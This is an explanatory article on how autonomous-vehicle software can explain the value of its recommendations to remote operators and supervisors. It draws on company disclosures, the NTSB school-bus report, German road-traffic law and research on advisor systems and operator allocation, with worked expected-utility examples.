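# Explaining the Utility of AI Recommendations to Operators of Autonomous Vehicles

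## Who operates an autonomous vehicle and what the system recommends

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck, aircraft or ship in which software steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a driver, pilot or helmsman. Most still depend on operators, the people who supervise, advise or remotely drive one or more of these vehicles. For example, an operator in an operations centre tells a robotaxi which lane a row of cones closes, or approves a detour around a blocked street. Another oversees several drones and decides which of them needs help. Software increasingly recommends what operators should do, and they have to decide, often within seconds, whether to follow the recommendation. Research on explaining the utility of recommendations aims to give operators a usable account of what they would gain by following one instead of doing something else.

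Autonomous vehicles still have operators because every driving system works only within limits set by its makers, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain. When the software reaches them or cannot interpret a scene, it usually slows the car down, pulls over and stops. This prevents crashes but can cause other problems. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of these problems. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. In 2026, one stopped in the way of an emergency medical vehicle near a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas. The reports come from news stories, hearings and court papers, so they don't show how often this happens, but they do show why a company wants somebody available who can get a stopped car moving.

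### The operator's roles

Companies, lawyers and engineers have used the terms for remote operation inconsistently. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) proposes classifying remote operation of road vehicles by which stage of the driving software receives the operator's input. The Sense stage turns camera and laser data into a picture of the surroundings and predicts how other road users will move. The Plan stage picks a manoeuvre, a path and a speed, and the Act stage turns the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Input at the Sense or Plan stage is remote assistance, in which the vehicle keeps doing the driving, while input at the Act stage is remote driving.

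An operator's equipment does not determine whether their work counts as assistance. Suppose the software has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, and an operator with a steering wheel and pedals holds the wheel straight to show that the car could drive over it. Shi and colleagues count this as assistance if the software uses it only as information about the shadow and the wheel doesn't directly control the car.

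Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes an ordinary case of remote assistance. A robotaxi reaches a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones and sends a human agent a question about which lane the cones close. The agent can watch live feeds from the exterior cameras, rewind them, and view a 3D rendering of what the software has detected. In the hardest cases, the agent may propose a path.

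The best public record of remote driving is a set of letters in which seven companies describe their own practices. The companies were replying to 14 questions about remote operators that US senator Edward Markey sent them in February 2026, according to his office. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, rules out remote driving for Aurora's driverless trucks. Tesla writes that, once other options have failed, an operator may take direct control of a robotaxi that is stationary or barely moving and drive it out of an awkward position at up to 10 mph.

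In one form of remote assistance, the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre and a person decides whether to approve it. Motional's letter describes a robotaxi that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area. The car stops and sends the centre a description of the situation and a plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past the blockage instead of waiting for it to clear.

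Supervising several vehicles is a different job because the operator has limited attention to divide among them. For example, one person might oversee six drones that search a coastline for a missing boat. Each drone flies itself, while the supervisor chooses which camera feed to inspect and whether to pull a drone out of one sector to cover another when a battery runs low. A supervisor ashore with several cargo ships faces a similar choice when two of them run into heavy traffic at once.

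The operator can also be the person in the driver's seat. At Level 3 of the six-level driving automation scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, the car drives itself under set conditions and its occupant must take over on request, for example when a motorway traffic jam ends in roadworks. That occupant has been on standby throughout, unlike the police officer who moved the stopped Waymo in Austin. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that he needed about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute more, in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automation and drive the car into a garage.

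### Four exchanges, and who has the final say

Four kinds of message can reach an operator's screen, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

The system may recommend an action. Shi and colleagues describe a version for remote driving in which the vehicle's software draws a proposed path over the camera image. The operator follows the path manually, departing from it where necessary. The operator has the final say here, unless a safety function on the vehicle blocks an input likely to cause a collision.

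The system may ask for a fact it lacks without proposing anything, as in the case of the cones. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that the driving software makes the final decision and may use or reject the agent's advice. The company's letter adds that the software resolves the great majority of its requests before an agent has answered. The safety engineer Philip Koopman disputes the company's framing in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, arguing that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators.

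Waymo is right about the category by Shi and colleagues' test, since even a proposed path enters at the Plan stage. But the software's final say protects against bad advice only to the extent that the software still has its own evidence to check the advice against. Shi and colleagues point out that if an assistant reports that an area is drivable where the vehicle had detected an object, the software may then ignore the object, and its collision avoidance may no longer be reliable. They therefore want the assistant to keep watching until the vehicle is back on familiar ground.

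When the system asks for approval, it already has a plan. Motional's agents can approve the plan, but the car carries it out only if its own sensors show at that moment that it can do so safely. May Mobility's letter describes the same arrangement, in which agents approve choices that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, and the software can still reject, adjust or delay them. The manoeuvre therefore needs both the agent's approval and the software's acceptance. A request for approval is also a recommendation to approve, and of the exchanges now in use on public roads, it is the one where an operator most clearly needs to know the value of approving.

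Finally, the system may recommend which vehicle to attend to. In the robotaxi business, this is mostly an order. Tesla's operators connect to a car only when internal software assigns them to it, and Waymo's software matches each request with an available agent who holds the right certificate. A drone supervisor, however, makes the final decision and can look at drone two even if the software highlights drone four. Explaining why drone four comes first could therefore change what the supervisor does, but an explanation can't change which vehicle an agent attends to if the agent cannot decline the assignment.

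### How many operators for how many vehicles

In a post of 17 February 2026, Waymo reported that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles that drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides each week. That is roughly 43 vehicles for each agent on duty. The agents do not monitor vehicles. They wait in a common pool, handle a request in seconds and return to the pool. Because Waymo runs shifts around the clock, it must employ many more than 70 agents in total. Jalopnik mistook the on-duty figure for the whole workforce in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*.

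Waymo wrote in a letter the same day that about half of the agents are in Arizona and Michigan and the other half are in the Philippines. Only staff in the United States handle collisions, dealings with the police and other complex events. Of the seven companies, only Waymo uses operators overseas, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

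The fleet has grown since. Jalopnik put it at over 3,800 vehicles in September 2026. A month later, Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cited a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed sources, of roughly 4,000 cars, with 8,000 planned for the end of 2026 and 20,000 for the end of 2027. The count of agents dates from February, so dividing the newer fleet figures by it would give a misleading ratio. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects to need fewer, because its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves.

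Outsiders cannot check that expectation. Axios reports that none of the seven companies disclosed how often remote assistants step in, and Waymo treats both that figure and its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. Motional does not give its total number of remote interactions, but it says that unusual static obstacles made up about 90% of them in 2022 and make up about 6% now.

### What following a recommendation is worth

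A small example with invented numbers introduces the ideas behind the calculation. A robotaxi is stopped behind a delivery van that blocks its lane on a two-way street. The system recommends that the operator approve crossing the centre line to pass. The alternative is to wait until the van leaves.

A goal is something the decision should achieve or avoid. The two goals here are to lose little time and to avoid forcing an oncoming car to brake hard. A weight is the number that sets how much one goal counts against the other. Suppose each minute of delay subtracts 1 point and each hard stop subtracts 20. Somebody has to choose the number 20, because no fact about the street determines it. The utility of an outcome is its score by these goals and weights. Passing takes half a minute, so a clean pass scores −0.5 and a pass that forces a hard stop scores −20.5.

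Nobody knows beforehand which outcome will follow an action, so the system multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds the results. The sum is the action's expected utility.

| Action | Outcome | Probability | Utility | Expected utility of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | No hard stop | 95% | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| | Hard stop | 5% | −20.5 | |
| Wait | Van leaves after 1 minute | 50% | −1 | −4 |
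| | Van leaves after 7 minutes | 50% | −7 | |

The utility of the recommendation is the difference between the two actions' scores, −1.5 − (−4) = 2.5 points. It depends heavily on the weight given to a hard stop. At a weight of 100 points, passing scores −5.5, which is 1.5 points worse than waiting. The two actions score the same at a weight of 70. An operator who thinks a hard stop is worse than 70 minutes of delay should therefore refuse the recommendation, even if they accept every probability in the table.

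It also depends on what would happen later, and therefore on the policy. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in every state. One policy is "Wait until the van leaves." A better one is "Wait one minute, then pass if the van is still there." Half the time, the van leaves during that minute and the car loses only the minute, for a value of −1. Otherwise, the car loses the minute and then passes, which has an expected value of −1.5, for a total of −2.5. The average is −1.75, so the recommendation to pass at once is only 0.25 points better than this policy. The street, the van and the weights are the same as before, and only the alternative has changed, so an operator needs to know the alternative to interpret a figure for what a recommendation is worth.

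A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose the operator approves, the car passes cleanly, and the van drives off one minute after the car first stopped. If the operator had refused, the car would have lost one minute instead of half a minute. Approving gained half a point here, though its expected gain over waiting for the van was 2.5. If an oncoming car had braked hard, approving would have lost 19.5 points, but it might still have been the right decision given what anyone knew at the time. The operator sees the outcome of only one choice, so the other must be estimated with a model of the street, which limits how accurate the counterfactual can be.

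### Explaining the vehicle and explaining the recommendation

To explain what the vehicle is doing, an operator might be told that the car has stopped because a van blocks the lane, and that it plans to cross the centre line because the oncoming lane looks clear. Even if accurate, this may not help the operator decide whether to approve the plan. To explain the value of approving it, the operator would also be told that passing now saves three and a half minutes on average compared with waiting for the van to go, with a 5% risk of a hard stop, but saves almost no time if the car could instead wait a minute and look again.

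The value in question is also now that of the operator's own act, which can differ from the value of the vehicle's manoeuvre. A car that can refuse an approved manoeuvre will sometimes wait anyway, in which case the approval has gained nothing. While the drone supervisor spends a minute on drone four, drone two goes without help. The system has to account for this when it recommends attending to drone four, even though an explanation of drone four's behaviour would not include it.

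The letters to Senator Markey describe tools of the first kind. Zoox writes that its operators can see what the driving software detects and what it intends to do, and Motional's agents receive the situation and the plan. None of the seven letters mentions showing an operator how much better it would be to approve the system's proposal than to choose a specific alternative. The companies kept many operational details confidential, so some may have such a display.

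## Why an operator must be able to judge a recommendation

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo robotaxi with nobody aboard stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, and Texas law forbids drivers to pass a bus showing these signals. While the robotaxi waited, three cars passed the bus. The robotaxi's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went past, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, the car behind it did the same, and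 there was no crash.

The account shows that the agent's answer was wrong and that the car moved off after receiving it. The NTSB has not said what the agent could see, why they answered that way, or how much weight the software gave the answer. All aspects of the incident, including its probable cause, remain under investigation. Shepardson (2026) writes in the Reuters article *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing traffic prompted the robotaxi's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

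It is also too early to blame the agent alone for the incident. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. By then, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. According to Shepardson, Waymo said a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then proceeding. The car in January also stopped and then proceeded, but it did so after receiving an answer from a human.

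The robotaxi's prompt was a question rather than a recommendation and, as quoted by the NTSB, did not include what the car would do after a "Yes" or a "No". But the answer was still relevant to whether the car should pass or wait, and wrongly passing could do far more harm than wrongly waiting. An operator who has to approve a recommendation to pass faces the same imbalance.

### How accurate an operator has to be

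An example with invented numbers shows how much the imbalance matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the bus's signals are active. A car loses 100 points if it passes while the signals are active, 1 point if it waits while they are off, and nothing otherwise. A car that always waits loses 0.5 points on average.

Now suppose that the car asks an operator and obeys the answer. The operator is right 98% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. The average cost has two parts:

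- The signals are on and the operator says "No": 0.5 × 0.02 × 100 = 1 point.
- The signals are off and the operator says "Yes": 0.5 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.01 points.

Obeying this operator loses 1.01 points, about twice as many as always waiting. In general, the loss from obeying is 50.5 times the operator's error rate, so obeying is better than waiting only if the operator is wrong less than about 1% of the time.

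The car could also treat the answer as evidence instead of obeying it. Imagine 1,000 such buses, of which 500 have active signals. The operator mistakenly says "No" for 10 of those 500 and correctly says "No" for 490 of the others. Since 10 of the 500 "No" answers are wrong, there is still a 2% chance that the signals are on after a "No". Passing then has an expected penalty of 2 points, compared with 0.98 for waiting, so the car would keep waiting. It would also wait after a "Yes", so neither answer would change what it does, and there was no point in asking this operator.

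Whether 98% accuracy is enough for the car to obey the operator depends on the stakes and on the evidence the car already has. If the penalty for passing an active bus were 49 points instead of 100, obeying the operator and always waiting would score the same on average. If the car's sensors had already reduced the chance of active signals to 5%, a "No" from the same operator would reduce it to about 0.1%. The car would then lose about 0.1 points on average by passing and almost a full point by waiting, so it should pass.

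Nor is overall accuracy the right thing for the operator to aim at. Compare the operator above with one who answers "Yes" whenever they are in doubt:

| What the car does | Active signals that the operator misses | Inactive signals that the operator calls active | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits | – | – | 0.50 |
| Obeys an operator who errs equally in both directions | 2% | 2% | 1.01 |
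| Obeys an operator who says "Yes" when in doubt | 0.5% | 10% | 0.30 |

The cautious operator is right a little less than 95% of the time, yet the car loses less than a third as much by obeying them, because almost all of their mistakes are minor. But an operator can favor the less serious mistake only if they know which one it is. Someone who sees a question about flashing lights, with other requests waiting, might reasonably try to give the most probable answer, which is the wrong aim given these losses.

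The operator needs to know what the vehicle will do after each possible answer and how bad each mistake would be. It also helps to know what probability the software already assigns to each possibility, and on what evidence. If the car stopped because its cameras detected a stop arm, an operator who sees no stop arm on a blurred feed has a reason to look again. The operator should also know whether they can decline to answer, and whether the vehicle can safely stay where it is in the meantime.

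### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Unlike a question, a recommendation proposes an answer. An operator who approves every recommendation adds nothing to the system's judgement, and one who rejects recommendations without good reason makes the system useless. Researchers call the desirable behaviour appropriate reliance, which means following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Following a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

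A good decision can turn out badly, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether an operator relied too much on the system. Approving the robotaxi's plan to pass the delivery van was over-reliance only if waiting was clearly better given the evidence available at the time.

The share of recommendations that operators approve also does not show whether they rely on the system appropriately. Suppose that a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. One operator finds the 10 wrong ones and rejects them. Another rejects 10 at random and so, on average, rejects 9 right ones and approves 9 wrong ones. Both operators approve 90%, so a company that counted only approvals could not tell them apart. If a new display raised the rate to 95%, the company also could not tell whether the display had helped.

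Operators need more than a general sense of how far to trust the system. An explanation helps them tell good recommendations from bad ones only if it differs between the two. "Oncoming lane clear" doesn't help if it appears both when a robotaxi's sensors can see 200 metres down the road and when a van blocks their view beyond 30 metres. A line on the camera image marking how far the sensors can see would show the difference.

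It is not always clear that rejecting a recommendation was a mistake, because the operator may have information the software lacks or may apply different weights. If an operator refuses to pass the van because they give a hard stop more weight than the company does, the refusal is right by the operator's weights but counts as under-reliance by the company's. Unless the display shows the weight, neither side can tell whether they disagree about the traffic or about how much a hard stop matters.

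### Situation awareness and what the system should show

To judge a recommendation, an operator needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. At the school bus, that means seeing the lights and the stop arms, understanding that children are boarding and that traffic must not pass, and foreseeing that a child might run into the road. An operator could fail at any of these steps, and the remedies differ. A sharper image or another camera view helps an operator who has missed the lights, but not one who has seen them and doesn't know what they mean in Texas.

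Remote assistants are at a disadvantage when judging a recommendation. A driver who has been watching the road has already seen a bus slow down and its lights come on, but a remote assistant who takes the next request from a shared pool has to work out the scene from scratch. A supervisor of several drones may understand one well but have an outdated picture of another that changed course while they weren't looking.

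The software is part of the situation too. An operator can have a perfect view of the street and still not know that the car has mistaken a parked van for a queue of traffic. In 2014, Chen and colleagues proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which sets out what an autonomous system should make visible about itself. Its three levels correspond to perceiving, understanding and foreseeing. In the case of the van, they might look like this:

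- **What the system is doing.** The car has stopped behind a van and plans to cross the centre line.
- **Why.** The van blocks the lane, the oncoming lane appears clear, and the software expects waiting to cost more than passing.
- **What it expects.** Passing takes half a minute, with a 5% risk of forcing an oncoming car to brake hard.

The three levels make a useful checklist, but a display could cover all of them without showing the utility of the recommendation. The third level, as filled in above, includes a forecast for passing but not for waiting, and none of the levels includes the weights. The model describes what makes a system understandable, but a fully understandable system can still recommend the second-best action.

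Designers also have some freedom to decide what satisfies a level. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, built a tablet display for pairs of people who controlled nine small ground robots together, and matched its features to the model's levels. For the level of foreseeing, they used a text log of the other operators' last three commands. Such a log may help someone guess what a teammate will do next, but it doesn't forecast what the robots will do or how well the task will go. One therefore learns little from a claim that a display provides "all three levels" without looking at what is on the screen.

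### Reasons not to explain

Every explanation takes time to read, and some operators have very little. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, a Level 3 car usually gives the person in the driver's seat only a few seconds' notice before they have to take over. That is too little time to compare two manoeuvres in a written table. A short, unambiguous instruction is probably the best the car can offer, and any explanation has to come either in training or afterwards.

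Workload is a related problem. Patel and colleagues describe a trade-off: sparse information tends to harm decisions and awareness, while detailed information tends to take more mental effort to process. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since the 18 university students in their study reported the least effort when the display showed the most information. But the students were moving objects around a laboratory with robots that waited for commands, which is much less demanding than supervising vehicles in traffic, so the result doesn't show that a busy operator would cope equally well.

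A system may also be reliable enough that checking its recommendations isn't worth the time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that following a wrong recommendation does as much harm as a 100-minute delay, and that reading the explanation and checking it takes 10 seconds and catches 80% of wrong recommendations. If 1 recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, checking prevents harm equal to about 5 seconds of delay per recommendation, which is less than the 10 seconds it takes. If 1 in 100 is wrong, it prevents harm equal to 48 seconds. The break-even point is about 1 wrong recommendation in 480. If other vehicles have to wait while the operator reads, checking causes more delay, so skipping it makes sense even with a less reliable system.

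For some dangers, a fixed rule may do better than an informed person. In the school bus example, always waiting does so little harm that most operators could not improve on it. An engineer could reasonably conclude that the car should never pass a possibly active school bus on a remote agent's word alone, and that working on this rule would be more useful than explaining the stakes to the agent. A bus parked with faulty lights could then hold up a robotaxi indefinitely, but the software could limit the delay by asking again after a minute or by asking two agents.

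These arguments are right about many recommendations, but the argument from reliability is easy to misapply because the relevant error rate is the one among recommendations that reach an operator. A driving system might choose correctly in 9,999 out of 10,000 situations, but it requests help with difficult ones, where it could be wrong far more often. The software's overall record therefore doesn't justify quick approvals.

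The time available for checking also varies with the vehicle. An operator can often spend 20 seconds on a robotaxi that has already stopped in a safe place, but may not have that long for a drone with a low battery or a ship closing on another. A check is worth making when its result could change the decision and the wrong decision would have serious consequences. At the school bus, the operator needs to check whether the lights are on. If the van's lane is clearly blocked, the operator can skip that check and look at how far the car can see.

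### The duty to assess in German law

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required every autonomous road vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a person who decides whether to approve a proposed manoeuvre and can switch off the driving function. The supervisor does not drive or watch continuously. The system must alert them when they need to approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the vehicle, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024).

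The duty arises when a vehicle cannot go on without breaking a traffic rule, for example when a van blocks the lane beside a solid centre line. The vehicle must then enter what the Act calls a minimal risk condition, which means stopping in the safest place it can reach with its hazard lights on. Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (2003), a state inspectorate's edition of the Act updated to January 2026, sets out the rules for what happens next in sections 1e and 1f. In translation, section 1e(2) no. 4 requires the vehicle to propose "possible driving manoeuvres for continuing the journey" and supply "data for assessing the situation", so that the supervisor can decide whether to release the manoeuvre.

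Section 1f(2) no. 1 obliges the supervisor to assess the manoeuvre and release the vehicle for it once three conditions hold. The vehicle must have signalled the manoeuvre, and carrying it out must not endanger road safety. The remaining condition concerns the information on which the supervisor decides:

> "die vom Fahrzeugsystem bereitgestellten Daten ihr eine Beurteilung der Situation ermöglichen"

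Under the Act, the data that the vehicle system provides must enable the supervisor to assess the situation. A supervisor who receives a proposal with a frozen video feed therefore has no duty to release the proposed manoeuvre. But if the data are good enough and the manoeuvre is safe, the supervisor must release it, and cannot leave the car where it is simply to avoid responsibility. The Act is meant to prevent both over-reliance and under-reliance on recommendations.

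The request also differs from the one in Austin, which was only about the bus. Under section 1e, the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor, who can see what will follow from their consent. Under section 1e(2) no. 5 of the Act, if a supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must bring itself into the minimal risk condition.

The Act requires a safe choice, not the best available one. A supervisor could approve the worse of two safe options and still fully meet the duty. The vehicle must supply enough data to assess the situation, but these provisions do not require it to show how much better its proposal is than waiting or than another safe manoeuvre. A display of the street, the proposed path and the nearby traffic might satisfy the Act without showing any of the factors that determine the recommendation's utility.

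Supervisors can be held liable for an accident, so they have a personal interest in whether the data were good enough. In Germany, a driver involved in an accident has to show that they were not at fault, and the vehicle's owner is liable regardless of fault. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that the presumption of fault does not apply to technical supervisors, who are liable under general tort law if they breach their duties negligently or intentionally. After an accident, a court might therefore have to decide what a careful supervisor would have concluded from the screen. Section 1g requires the owner to store the number and times of released manoeuvres, and the commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside. Its list doesn't expressly include the proposal and data that the vehicle sent to the supervisor, although these would be the best evidence of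 whether the supervisor could have assessed the proposal.

The supervisor may also have to do several things at once. When a vehicle enters the minimal risk condition, section 1f(2) no. 4 requires them to contact its occupants immediately and take the steps needed for road safety. They may be reassuring a passenger while assessing the manoeuvre that would get the vehicle moving. The law partly addresses the problem of time. Section 1e(2) no. 9 requires the vehicle to signal clearly when a manoeuvre needs to be released. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the regulation that implements the Act, also requires owners applying for approval of an operating area to show that the supervisor will be able to release manoeuvres there at any time.

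The Act has a different rule for the driver of a Level 3 car. Drivers may turn their attention away from the traffic, but section 1b requires them to take over without delay when the system requests it, or when obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer drive as intended. They have no duty to assess the request first, which fits the few seconds they have. An explanation of the value of taking over could therefore do little for them at that moment.

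When Germany introduced these rules, neither the EU nor the UN had rules on the use of autonomous vehicles, according to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Since 2022, EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 has governed the type approval of the driving systems in fully automated vehicles, so far for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. The government's bill to amend the German Act (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026) now lets an EU type approval take the place of the national operating permit. It leaves sections 1e(2) and 1f unchanged, so on the wording of the Act, a vehicle with EU approval must still propose manoeuvres and supply the data to assess them when it operates in Germany. The Bundestag passed the bill on 26 March 2026 without changing those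 provisions (Bundesrat, *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften*, 2026).

There is little practical experience so far to show how much data is enough. As of May 2026, manufacturers had not introduced driverless vehicles in Germany in significant numbers, though many cities were testing them in public transport.

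## How a system calculates which action to recommend

A display can show a recommendation's utility only if the software has calculated it. *Advice Provision in Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Trabelsi, Shabat and colleagues, 2023) describes one method, the TeleOperator Advisor, which advises an operator who is driving a car remotely and may ignore the advice. It is designed for two situations: overtaking a slow vehicle on a highway, and approaching a traffic light that may turn red.

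### From goals to a recommendation

The Advisor repeats its calculation every 30 milliseconds. For overtaking, it first narrows the problem to the nearest vehicle ahead and the nearest vehicles in front and behind in the left lane. It also drops actions that make no sense at that moment. It rules out overtaking if the car is already in the leftmost lane, if the slow vehicle is still more than 12 seconds ahead, or if the Advisor recommended slowing down in the last 0.3 seconds. Conditions like the last one keep the display from flickering between contradictory instructions.

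The Advisor then estimates how long each remaining action would take the operator. Each operator has a parameter, ρ, that ranges from 0 for very quick to 1 for very slow. Its initial value comes from a standard test of visual reaction time. The estimate for overtaking is a fixed time multiplied by ρ. If the fixed time is 10 seconds, an operator with a ρ of 0.5 would need 5 seconds and one with a ρ of 0.8 would need 8. If a car in the left lane will draw level in 6.5 seconds, only the first operator has time to overtake. The traffic is the same for both, so an accurate explanation to the second operator would have to mention how quickly they act.

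Next come the scores. Each action gets a score for each goal, and each goal has a weight:

| Goal | Weight when overtaking | Weight at a traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a collision | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Keep a safe distance from vehicles and obstacles | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Avoid emergency braking | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Avoid excessive mental load | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Avoid running a red light | – | 0.25 |

The Advisor multiplies each score by the weight of its goal and adds the results:

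U(a) = Σ w(g) × μ(s, a, g, ρ)

Here, μ is the score of action a on goal g in situation s for an operator with parameter ρ, w(g) is the weight of the goal, and the sum runs over all the goals. The Advisor recommends the action with the highest total. An experienced driver chose the goals and weights and checked them by driving in the simulator. A human expert writes the rules that produce the scores and may use only a few values per goal, for example three.

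After the operator completes a manoeuvre, the Advisor updates ρ by adding seven eighths of the old value to one eighth of the new measurement. An operator at 0.5 who overtakes as slowly as someone at 0.9 would move to 0.55, so one slow manoeuvre changes ρ only a little. The published formula uses the manoeuvre's duration in seconds as the new measurement. This can't be quite right, because ρ lies between 0 and 1 and an eight-second overtake would raise it from 0.5 to over 1.4. The duration presumably needs scaling first.

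### Rules in place of scores

The version that people tried out did not calculate most of these scores. Trabelsi and colleagues had too little data to estimate them, so they wrote rules intended to pick the action that would have scored highest. If overtaking has survived the first filter, the Advisor recommends it when three conditions hold:

- The car is at least 2 seconds from hitting the slow vehicle.
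- The left lane is moving at least as fast as the current one.
- No vehicle in the left lane would come within 0.25 seconds of the car during the manoeuvre, assuming that everyone keeps a constant speed.

The system recommends slowing down if a collision is less than 2 seconds away and the car is travelling at at least 1.2 metres per second. Otherwise it shows nothing.

These rules and the formula would probably not always agree. None of the four overtaking goals is to save time, and following a slow car at a safe distance seems to serve all four at least as well as pulling out into faster traffic. By the published weights, the Advisor should therefore seldom recommend overtaking, but the rules recommend it whenever a faster lane is clear. The preference for saving time must come from the rules, so an operator who saw only the four weights would misunderstand why the arrow appeared.

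The rules also don't calculate how much better overtaking is. They lead to the same recommendation whether the gap in the left lane is 0.3 seconds or 5 seconds. They don't account for the chance that a driver in the left lane speeds up, whereas the expected utilities in the delivery-van example included a probability for each possible outcome.

### What the advice did for drivers

Trabelsi and colleagues tested the Advisor with 22 participants, most of them computer science students, who drove a simulated car with the arrow keys. Each participant completed 12 short tasks, six with advice and six without. Half of the participants began with the advice. The advice was a green arrow for overtaking, a red triangle for slowing down, or a stop sign at a traffic light.

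| Measure | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of red-light violations | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Perceived workload (NASA-TLX questionnaire) | 40.77 | 47.55 |
| Collisions in 66 overtaking tasks | 15 | 15 |
| Safety of overtaking, rated from 1 to 7 | 4.95 | 4.73 |
| Efficiency of overtaking, rated from 1 to 7 | 5.12 | 4.79 |
| Average braking time when overtaking | 3.23 s | 3.75 s |
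| Average braking time at traffic lights | 4.42 s | 3.53 s |

The differences in collisions and rated safety were not statistically significant, but the others were. The red-light result is the most impressive. If the averages are per participant, they amount to 4 violations with advice and 18 without.

The result for collisions is much less encouraging. Trabelsi and colleagues call the number of collisions low, but there were 15 in 66 tasks, nearly one for every four, and avoiding them had by far the largest weight. Steering with arrow keys may have caused crashes that no advice about when to overtake could have prevented. The braking times are hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that less braking when overtaking may reflect better planning and that more braking at traffic lights indicates caution, but they admit the extra braking could also come from poorer planning.

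The study showed participants arrows and signs without giving reasons for them, so it tested only the advice. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that the traffic-light advice worked somewhat better because its reason was obvious, while people found it harder to see why they should overtake at a given moment. That is plausible, but testing it would have required showing some participants the arrow with a reason and others the arrow alone. They also did not report how often the advice was wrong or how often participants rejected it, so the study can't show whether participants relied on the advice appropriately or simply obeyed advice that was usually good.

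### Recommending where the operator should look

For a supervisor of several vehicles, the value of attending to one of them is the expected utility with the operator's attention minus the expected utility without it. Suppose that losing a drone costs 100 points and that three drones have these chances of being lost:

| Drone | Chance of loss without attention | Chance of loss with attention | Value of attention |
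|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Four | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Six | 3% | 3% | 0 points |

Drone two is in the most danger, but the operator can do little for it and should attend to drone four. A ranking by danger alone would put drone two first. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives robotaxis' plans an urgency score, which is closer to a ranking by danger.

"Without attention" can mean that nobody helps for the next minute or that nobody ever helps. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) studies delivery robots that sometimes get stuck in a city and need an operator to free them. It defines the benefit of attending to a robot as the robot's expected cost if an operator takes over now minus its expected cost if it carries on alone, so a negative number favours attending. Both include later costs.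 The simplest version assumes that an operator will be available at every later step, so the benefit measures only the harm of a short delay. If a stuck robot loses 4 points a minute, leaving it now loses about 4 points when help is certain to come in a minute, but about 120 when the next operator will be free in half an hour.

Dahiya and colleagues decide which robots to help by adding a penalty for using an operator's time. For each robot, they raise the penalty until helping it and leaving it alone are equally good. That penalty is the robot's Whittle index, and operators go to the robots with the highest indices. In simulations with up to 25 robots, this method had lower costs than ranking the robots by the simple benefit of help, which in turn did better than helping stuck robots at random. In teams small enough for the researchers to calculate the best possible policy, the index method's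 costs stayed within 1.13 times the optimum. The simulations had no human participants, treated all operators as identical, and assumed that the system knew each robot's chances of success with and without help.

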